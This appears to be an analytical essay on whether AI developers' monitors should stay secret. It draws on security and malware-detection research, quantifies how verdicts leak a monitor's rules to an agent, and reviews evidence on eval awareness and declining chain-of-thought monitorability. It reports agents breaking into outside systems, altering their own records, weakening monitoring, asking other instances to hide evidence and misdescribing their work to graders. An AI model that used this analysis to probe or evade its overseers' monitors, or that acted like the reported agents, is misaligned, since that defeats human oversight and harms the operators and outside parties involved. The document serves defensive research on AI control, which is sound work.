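Pavlovic nevertheless disputes Kerckhoffs's principle, using a distinction from game theory. In a game of *imperfect* information, the players know each other's aims and methods but not each other's current position, such as the cards in their hands. In a game of *incomplete* information, they don't know each other's aims and methods either. Kerckhoffs and Shannon treat security as a game of imperfect information, in which only the key is hidden. Pavlovic thinks real security is a game of incomplete information, so a defender can gain by studying the attacker's methods and hiding its own.

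He also questions the common assumption that attackers will find any attack that exists. An attack may be easy to run but very hard to invent. His extreme example is an imaginary system that nobody could break without producing a proof that P differs from NP. Such a proof probably exists, but nobody has found it. This kind of protection depends on how good attackers are at inventing attacks. Park and Park report that AI tools have made finding security flaws far more efficient and accessible to more people.

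Swire argues that secrecy works best when attackers can try only once, learn little from each attempt, and don't share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves on the path to a house may well catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk around it. Firewalls and mass-market software face the opposite conditions, because attackers can probe them from anywhere with little effort and tell each other the results. When Swire wrote, the U.S. military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

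Unlike a pit, a hidden camera doesn't reveal itself when it works. An intruder can walk past it many times and learn nothing unless someone later uses the pictures. Swire concludes that secrecy is more useful for surveillance than for most other defences. A monitor can work like either one. If it blocks an action, the agent learns that the action was unacceptable, but if it silently records the action for a person to read later, the agent may learn nothing.

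The attacker's access also matters. Aitel (2004) objected on a security mailing list that an attacker can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that this isn't true if the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker can't reach it continuously. An agent with full access to a monitor can run it as many times as it needs, but an agent with only query access may not be able to if the developer limits the number of queries.

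*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate organisations use the same system and there is no way to warn only the friendly ones. It helps them least in a setting like the military, where commanders know who their own people are and can order a repair. A company's internal monitor resembles the military case because the company can fix it without telling outsiders. But an agent that submits work all day can probe the monitor as easily as a hacker can probe a firewall.

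### Does openness help the defender?

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that under ideal conditions it makes no difference whether a system is open or closed. He starts from a standard model of software testing. After testers have spent time t finding and fixing bugs, the chance that the next test causes a failure is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

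Now suppose that closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had already worked for a time t with full access, an attacker without access has a chance of only K/(λt) per attempt. But if the testers worked under the same handicap, they did only t/λ worth of effective testing. The attacker's chance is then

K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t,

the same as for an open system.

The two effects cancel only if secrecy hampers the testers as much as the attackers. A developer can give its own testers an advantage by letting them see the whole monitor while the agent sees only verdicts. However, Anderson warns that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the system. He also warns that a security system can be brittle if its flaws are related. For example, the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had been around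 for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in them. After the first attacks became public in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Park and Park reach a conclusion less favourable to secrecy. In their model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find and bad ones exploit it. Only closed systems cost anything to examine, and bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so the cost deters good hackers more than bad ones. Park and Park prove that if there are enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

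The result depends on well-meaning outsiders who would examine the system if it were open. Widely used software may attract many of them, but a company's internal monitor may attract hardly any, and the agent would still read the published design. The proof also assumes that at least some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost, and Park and Park acknowledge that it doesn't immediately extend to cases where everyone faces a cost.

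Some evidence supports keeping particular flaws secret. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. This doesn't contradict Park and Park, because publishing a specific weakness can help attackers immediately even if an open design would have helped people find and fix more weaknesses.

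### Known thresholds and known tests

Many monitors raise an alarm when some measurement passes a threshold. In 1984, Cohen suggested looking for viruses by counting events that are rare in normal use, such as one user's influence appearing in other people's files. He noted that attackers who know the threshold can make a virus that stays within it, so he suggested a threshold that adapts, which attackers can't easily find.

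Even a known threshold provides some protection, because it limits how fast an agent can do harm. Suppose a company's monitor stops any agent that reads more than 50 customer records an hour. An agent that knows this can read 50 an hour without being stopped, but at that rate it would need more than two years to copy a million records. Cohen made a similar point about viruses, which defenders might slow down without much inconvenience to legitimate users. The threshold is useless if a single record is enough to cause the harm.

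Cohen also argued for using a variety of defences. For any given defence, some virus can get around it, so if everyone used the same defence, a single "ultimate virus" could defeat it everywhere. If defences vary, a virus that defeats one may fail against another.

*Formal Model Proposal for (Malware) Program Stealth* (Filiol, 2007) summarises Filiol and Josse's 2007 result that any antivirus method amounts to one or more statistical tests. Each test measures something about a file or a computer and compares the result with what is normal. Attackers who know what a test measures can try to produce malware whose measurements look normal.

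This can badly weaken a detector. *Relative entropy* is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero if they are identical. Suppose the relative entropy between clean and infected computers on some measurement is 0.01, using natural logarithms. By a theorem that Filiol applies to malware, a test that uses only this measurement and raises false alarms on 1% of clean computers can catch at most about 3% of infected ones.

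However, this limit applies only to that measurement, and the same malware may look very unusual by another. Filiol conjectures that malware can be perfectly undetectable only with respect to known detection methods, because its author can't anticipate every test a defender might invent, and malware can't imitate normal results on a test its author doesn't know about. But Filiol doesn't conclude that a secret design is enough. He applies Kerckhoffs's principle to malware authors too, and argues that their methods of hiding can't rely on secrecy of design alone.

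### What three virus scanners gave away

A test is hard to keep secret if attackers can see its results. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, asked whether someone could work out a virus scanner's detection rules from its verdicts alone. They tested three widely used commercial scanners, from Symantec (Norton), Sophos and McAfee, on eight known viruses that all three detected when unaltered. Without access to the scanners' code, they used an automated system to submit altered versions of each virus and record the verdicts.

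For many of the viruses, the verdicts were enough to identify the signature the scanner used. Christodorescu and Jha published results for four of them.

| Virus | Norton's signature | Sophos's signature | McAfee's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 1 statement | 12 statements | Whole virus |
| Melissa | Whole virus | Whole virus | 23 statements |
| Lucky2 | 1 statement | Whole virus | 4 statements |
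| Yovp | 2 statements | Whole virus | 6 statements |

The researchers got some confirmation by accident. When they saved a draft containing the recovered signatures, the antivirus program on one of their computers identified the document as infected and quarantined it.

Christodorescu and Jha concluded that it is important to keep a detection method secret, because attackers who know it can target their efforts better, and that the scanners protected this secret poorly. The number of verdicts needed to find a signature grew in proportion to the signature's length but only with the logarithm of the virus's length, so a long program was little protection. The scanners also missed many of the altered viruses, and the researchers called the state of the art "dismal". However, the three vendors had usually chosen different signatures for the same virus, so knowing one vendor's signature did not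 necessarily reveal another's. Cohen recommended this kind of variety.

Filiol (2006), in *Malware Pattern Scanning Schemes Secure Against Black-box Analysis*, later studied a larger group of commercial scanners and found that most failed to resist this kind of analysis. He proposed a randomized scheme that greatly limits what one attacker can learn, so only several attackers working together can get around it. *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017) reports recovering signatures from four commercial products and notes that attackers could use them to turn a scanner against its owner's data. Filippi (2026), in a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, trained neural networks to imitate closed antivirus products and reveal the patterns those products detect.

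These studies concern signature scanning, only one part of a modern antivirus product. If the monitor is a large AI model, its behaviour could be much harder to infer from its verdicts, because it has no short list of patterns to recover. But an agent may only need to find one kind of forbidden action that the monitor misses.

### How much a verdict reveals

A verdict of "blocked" or "passed" conveys at most one bit of information. Statisticians have studied a closely related leak from *holdout sets*, which are data that researchers set aside to test a predictive model on examples it has never seen. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that researchers who repeatedly adjust their models to results from the same holdout set can easily end up with a model that fits that set and little else.

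Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 formulas on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each formula is no better than a coin flip. The best one will typically get about 66 right by chance. If the researcher keeps that one, its score is misleading, even though the researcher never saw the questions.

One of the approaches used by Dwork and colleagues limits this effect by counting how many answers the researcher could have received. Suppose the holdout set has n random examples. For a formula chosen without looking at any results, the probability that its score differs from its true accuracy by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). After k yes-or-no answers, the researcher has seen one of at most 2^k possible sequences, so the final formula is one of at most 2^k formulas. The probability that its score is misleading is therefore at most

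2^k × 2e^(−2nτ²).

With 10,000 examples and a tolerance of five percentage points, this stays below 1% for up to 64 answers. After that, the scores may still be accurate, but this argument no longer guarantees it.

The same reasoning applies to a secret monitor. Suppose the developer picks a monitor at random from a large collection, and any forbidden action the agent chose in advance would get past it with probability at most p. After seeing k verdicts, the agent can base its action on which of the 2^k possible sequences it saw, so its chance of success is at most 2^k × p. The table shows this limit for p = 0.1%.

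| Verdicts seen | The agent's chance of success is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 25.6% |
| 10 or more | No guarantee |

This is a worst case, and most real verdicts reveal far less. For example, an agent learns nothing from the approval of a harmless change if it already knew the monitor would pass it. But the limit depends on a value of p that developers seldom know. It also requires a random choice among monitors that differ in what they miss. It therefore protects the randomly chosen part of the monitor, which works like a key, and gives no assurance about a design that is merely unpublished.

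Detailed feedback can reveal much more than one bit. In the opening case, the reviewer comments on particular lines of a change. If it can attach one comment to any of 1,000 lines and mark it with one of three levels of importance, it has 3,000 possible responses, which can convey up to 11.6 bits. This detail helps an honest agent fix its code, but it can also help a dishonest one learn what the reviewer notices.

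The leaks also add up. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, describes a measure of leakage that still works when each analysis depends on the results of the last. If many copies of an agent share their notes, the developer should therefore count every verdict that any of them has seen. This kind of collusion could defeat Filiol's scanning scheme, and Swire warned about the same sharing among attackers.

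### Making the secret last

The simplest way to protect a hidden monitor is to show the agent fewer of its verdicts. Like Swire's camera, the monitor can record suspicious actions for a person to review and let the agent continue. This is acceptable only if someone can undo the harm later or if the harm builds up slowly. Actions that nobody can undo have to be blocked, and blocking gives the agent information about the monitor. It therefore makes sense to block with public rules wherever an exact rule exists, as with the signed payments, and to save the hidden monitor for silent review.

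Dwork and colleagues use a similar division for holdout sets. Their method compares a model's score on the holdout set with its score on the training data. If the two roughly agree, the researcher gets the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout set. Otherwise, the researcher gets the holdout score with random noise added. A code reviewer could likewise show the agent the objections that follow from published rules and send any others only to a person.

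Pooling verdicts also limits what the agent learns. If the agent submits 40 changes and learns whether the monitor flagged each one, it receives up to 40 bits. If it learns only how many were flagged, the count has 41 possible values and conveys at most 5.4 bits. But an honest agent then can't tell which changes to fix. Delaying the verdicts prevents the agent from using them during the same task, and the developer may have changed the monitor by the time they arrive, but the total information stays the same.

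A developer can also use a *honeypot*, a decoy that looks valuable to an attacker but exists only to attract and expose attacks. For a coding agent, it might be a password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of trouble. Pavlovic illustrates the idea with a game in which two players fight over territory. The defender wins in the long run by giving up a little territory to lure the attacker in and watching the attacker's moves. If the defender only pushes back where the attacker pushes, the attacker can see where the defence is weakest and gains ground.

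Pavlovic sees a wider advantage in this. An attacker outside a fortress needs only one way in, while the defender has to guard them all. Once the attacker is inside, the defender needs to spot only one sign of the intrusion, and the attacker has to hide every sign. However, he acknowledges that his argument assumes an attacker who takes every bait and a defender who starts with enough territory to spare. Like the pit in Swire's example, a decoy also stops working on others once they know about it. A capable model may also recognise it as a test.

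Several different monitors are harder for an agent to learn about than one, especially if it sees only their combined verdict. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20% of forbidden actions and raises false alarms on 5% of permitted ones. If their errors are independent and any of them can block an action, together they miss only 0.8% but raise false alarms on about 14%. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the EMBER2024 results suggest that even separately built malware detectors share some weaknesses. Three monitors built from the same AI model may share many more.

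Finally, the developer can replace the monitor before the agent has learned too much about it. Swire's householder fills in the old pits between attacks and digs new ones in unpredictable places, so even a perfect map of the old pits doesn't help an intruder. A developer who chooses among monitors at random, as described above, could make a new choice after a fixed number of verdicts. With p at 0.1%, choosing again after every five verdicts would keep the agent's chance of success on its next action to at most 3.2%. A new choice restores the guarantee only if the agent can learn nothing about it from the old verdicts. A monitor retrained on slightly different data, for example, may have the same blind spots.

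### Testing a monitor that stays secret

A serious objection to secret monitors is that outsiders can't check an AI developer's claims about how well they work. Park and Park report a common view among security experts that companies take less care when nobody can see their mistakes. Swire adds that government agencies and companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society.

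Trusted outsiders could examine the monitor in private, as the embedded evaluators proposed by monika_j and Hobbhahn would. These auditors would need full access, because an auditor who sees only the monitor's verdicts is no better placed than the agent. They would also need to try hard to defeat the monitor, given Anderson's warning about evaluators paid by the vendor. But the more people know the design, the more likely it is to leak.

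Another answer is to publish the monitor's error rates but not its rules. This reveals very little, since a miss rate rounded to the nearest percentage point has 101 possible values and so conveys less than 7 bits. Antivirus companies have worked this way for decades, and Christodorescu and Jha describe how outside laboratories certified their products. To pass, a product had to detect every virus on a current list of those in circulation and at least 90% of a collection of other known viruses.

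But the laboratories didn't test altered versions of those viruses, and Christodorescu and Jha found that scanners often missed these. Even accurate certificates could therefore be weak evidence of how a product would perform against an adaptive adversary. *AV Testing Exposed*, by researchers at the antivirus company ESET, argues that errors in test design can easily favour one product drastically over another. It also asks whether vendors spend too much effort on doing well in tests. ESET has an interest in how people judge its products, but Dwork and colleagues raise the same concern about holdout sets.

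A published error rate is therefore more informative if the auditors say how they obtained it, including whether they let an adversary adapt to the monitor and how much access that adversary had. The auditors also have to keep their test cases secret from the developer, and this secrecy too weakens with use. In the example with 10,000 hidden cases, an auditor who told the developer only "pass" or "fail" after each revision could do so 64 times before the guarantee no longer held and the auditor needed new cases.

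## How far the malware comparison carries over to AI agents

Whether developers need to test their monitors against an adaptive adversary depends on how much an AI agent resembles a malware author. Malware authors who could test their work first have repeatedly got past detectors. Anyone who expects AI agents to do the same relies on five premises:

1. The agent knows the monitor.
2. It can try things out and see the verdicts.
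3. It can shape its behaviour to fit what it has learned.
4. It gets many attempts at low cost.
5. The harm fits inside what the monitor permits.

Scan4You's customers met all five. They also wanted to evade detection. Malware authors want this almost by definition, but an AI agent may not.

### Noticing a test and knowing the rules

Most evidence about what models know of their overseers comes from tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an early case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and obtained its protected answers. In the same month, OpenAI described a kind of reasoning about being assessed that had become more common in its models during training.

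Newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes how Anthropic tested the model, includes a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos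 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the model acted better or worse than it would have in real use.

A small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did measure an effect. It added one sentence to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests.

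None of these results shows that an agent knows a monitor's rules. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated that kind of knowledge from noticing a test. They gave OpenAI's agents long tasks that included warnings, restrictions or obstacles, and recorded how often the agents responded as they should. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. In peralice's experiment, the added sentence both announced a test and described what it measured, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

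Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. One would expect the opposite from agents that behave well only when they think someone is watching. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

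To evade a monitor, an agent therefore mostly needs to know the monitor's rules. The coding agent in the opening case can read them in the repository. An agent inside OpenAI may know from published accounts that several layers of monitoring exist, but those accounts don't include the layers' thresholds or instructions.

An agent's ability to recognise tests still causes a problem for monitors, because developers estimate miss rates partly with staged misconduct. If an agent can tell staged situations from real ones, a monitor's miss rate in the staged ones may be a poor guide to its miss rate in real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this awareness as one of the limits of fixed tests, and describes how the company combines such tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment.

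### Learning from verdicts

Scan4You's customers could test malware in private, but an agent normally sees a monitor's verdict only when the developer allows it. An agent's weights also usually stay fixed while it works, so although it can learn from verdicts during a task, it remembers them in the next task only if it can read its earlier notes or files.

Training offers much more opportunity to learn. A grader scores a model's attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If a monitor's verdicts affect the score, misbehaviour that the monitor misses scores better than misbehaviour it catches, so training favours undetected misbehaviour even if the model doesn't intend to evade the monitor. Scan4You's customers did this kind of selection by hand, on a far smaller scale.

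*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this pressure among several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor written reasoning. Another is accidentally letting the grader see the chain of thought. Developers know about the danger. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI refrains from training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

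There is good evidence that a model can fit its behaviour to what it believes about a grader. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned that the leaders valued finishing the task but the grader rewarded honesty.

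Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it tended to do what it thought the grader would reward rather than what it thought the leaders wanted.

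o3 is an old model by now, and a grader that hands out rewards differs from a monitor that looks for violations. But the experiment does show that a model can adapt to a rule it has only read about, without trying anything out first. Adapting doesn't have to mean evading, either. The copy that believed in an honest grader mostly kept its promise, and an agent that expects a monitor to catch a violation may respond by complying.

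### The cost of an attempt

A malware author whose file fails a private scan loses only a few minutes. An AI agent, however, acts on a system that the developer records, so a failed attempt can reveal how every other copy of the same model may behave. Suppose that a developer's agents do ten million tasks a month, that they attempt something forbidden in one task in 100,000, and that the monitor catches 90% of these attempts. The monitor misses about 10 attempts a month, some of which may do harm, but it reports about 90. The developer will soon know that the model has this tendency and can act on all the copies at once.

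This reasoning fails if the copies share a method that the monitor never catches, because there could then be no reports. It also requires someone to act on the reports. OpenAI did so when it paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar decision. Agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people, and the institute stopped its riskiest tests of this kind until it had improved its security.

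An agent can make attempts without consequence while nobody is watching, and a developer may have every means of penalizing attempts but not yet be using them. During OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 钛媒体 reports that the model carried out more than 17,000 operations and that nobody detected them in real time. After its own incident, AISI committed to live monitoring, tighter control of internet access, and a review of how it designs its tests.

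### Harm made of permitted steps

Whether an agent can do harm without breaking the monitor's rule depends on the agent's task and on the rule, and much less on how capable the agent is. An agent can't disguise theft as permitted work if the monitor blocks every unsigned payment, but harmful code can pass as a coding agent's normal output because writing code is its job.

Long tasks leave more room for such harm, because a series of steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved even though each step is allowed. OpenAI concluded from its incidents that a safety system for long-running agents must also check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to. It rebuilt its safeguards to look at whole trajectories, meaning everything an agent does during a task. It also turned the failures it observed into tests, and reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real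 use.

A monitor that predicts where a sequence of actions is heading is less exact than one that only blocks listed actions. Malware usually has to do something unusual on the victim's computer eventually, but an agent that does harm entirely through ordinary work may never do so. If so, a coding agent can be harder to monitor than malware.

### What a developer has that an antivirus vendor lacks

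An AI developer has more control over its agent than an antivirus vendor has over malware. The vendor protects computers it doesn't own against programs whose authors it may never identify. The developer usually runs the agent on its own machines. It decides which tools the agent has and whether the agent can reach the internet, and it can record every action. If something goes wrong, the developer can stop the agent, retrain it or withdraw it from use.

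The developer can often read the agent's reasoning as well, whereas malware comes with no plain-language account of its purpose. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a weak model monitoring a strong one did better when it used more computation on each case, and the extra computation helped more when it could also read the strong model's chain of thought. Such a monitor is therefore better placed than a filter that is weaker than the model and sees only the prompts.

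The same study found two other ways to help the monitor. Researchers can ask the agent follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers. They can also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which can be as capable and easier to monitor but needs more computation overall.

Records of real use are another advantage. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test in which a new model continues real conversations that people had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. Because the conversations are real, the new model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

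Companies that only rent a model are in a weaker position. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed how much of their models' reasoning the main providers showed customers in May 2026. OpenAI gave only summaries, and Anthropic left the reasoning out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A company that builds its own monitor around somebody else's agent may therefore have to judge the agent largely by its actions. If a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the advantages pass to whoever runs the model, who may not use them.

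### Whether the advantages are holding

Reading an agent's reasoning works best if the agent has to write it down to do anything difficult. AISI tested whether models need to do this by giving them mathematics problems and not letting them write out any steps. It measured each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes.

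Solving a mathematics problem differs from planning something forbidden, so we can't infer from the 40 minutes how elaborate a hidden plan could be. But monitors have relied on agents needing to write things down, and the 40 minutes do show that this need is much weaker than it was.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. In another test, with weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions than earlier models did.

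OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, suggests why this is happening. It studies how well a model can reason without writing and how well it can control what its reasoning contains, two rough indicators of how hard the model is to monitor. Models that learned to predict text better during pretraining, as measured by lower *perplexity*, were better at reasoning without writing, as were models with certain changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can increase its control over its reasoning, as can training on text written by other models.

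Developers do all these things to make models more capable, and nobody has to intend to make them secretive. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but they call both indicators imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives a reason for caution about one of them, the control models have over their reasoning. In that study, a monitor read the reasoning of 12 models without seeing their final answers. In some of the tests, it had to tell whether a planted hint or a misleading suggestion had influenced the model. Whether models with more control were also harder to monitor depended on the kind of control and on the test.

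Developers report similar changes in their own models. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. Some of its agents tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

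A better monitor can't make up for all of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and proposes an indicator for each. Only one of them concerns whether the monitor catches the harm. If the agent doesn't write down the reasoning that matters, the chain breaks before the monitor reads anything.

### Does monitoring only buy time?

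AISI has made the most detailed case that today's monitoring won't last without further work. In May 2026, its *Loss of Oversight* concluded that much oversight depends on properties that are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes effectively. By December, Taylor and colleagues had measured a decline in many of these properties, in some cases faster than they had expected. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If each verdict reveals a little about a secret monitor's rules, that will also favour the agent over time.

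The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents sometimes act against their operators. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including unauthorised access to outside companies' systems and a false tip to a real police department. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. In the sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated actions. AISI recommends tracking the decline, preserving the properties that make monitoring work, and developing other methods to fall back on. The extra time that monitoring provides is valuable if developers use it for this work.

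Others expect monitors to catch most of what happens, because ordinary agents seldom behave like adaptive adversaries. Several findings support this view. When AISI told Mythos 5.2 to escape from a simulated sandbox, the model refused in 64% of runs, even though it was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did better in real use than in tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR credits OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring with bringing relevant incidents to light.

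Both bodies of evidence have gaps. AISI's tests show what models can do when instructed, not what they do unprompted. The reassuring findings rest mostly on counts of misconduct that somebody noticed, and such counts can easily mislead, as peralice found. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model, and at first even the few cases that the grader flagged looked like false alarms. On closer inspection, the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also exploited flaws in a task from another benchmark. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 makes false claims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly at avoiding obvious bait.

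Because of the same difficulty, METR concludes that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, since the models may have learned to evade detection. It finds this especially plausible because in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A developer would see fewer detected incidents whether its agents were behaving better or getting better at hiding.

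To tell these apart, researchers need known cases of misconduct in work that resembles real use closely enough that the agent doesn't treat it as a test. Developers can build such cases from their records of users' conversations, but those conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see them. For now, a monitor's developers are best placed to find out whether it is missing more misconduct than it used to.
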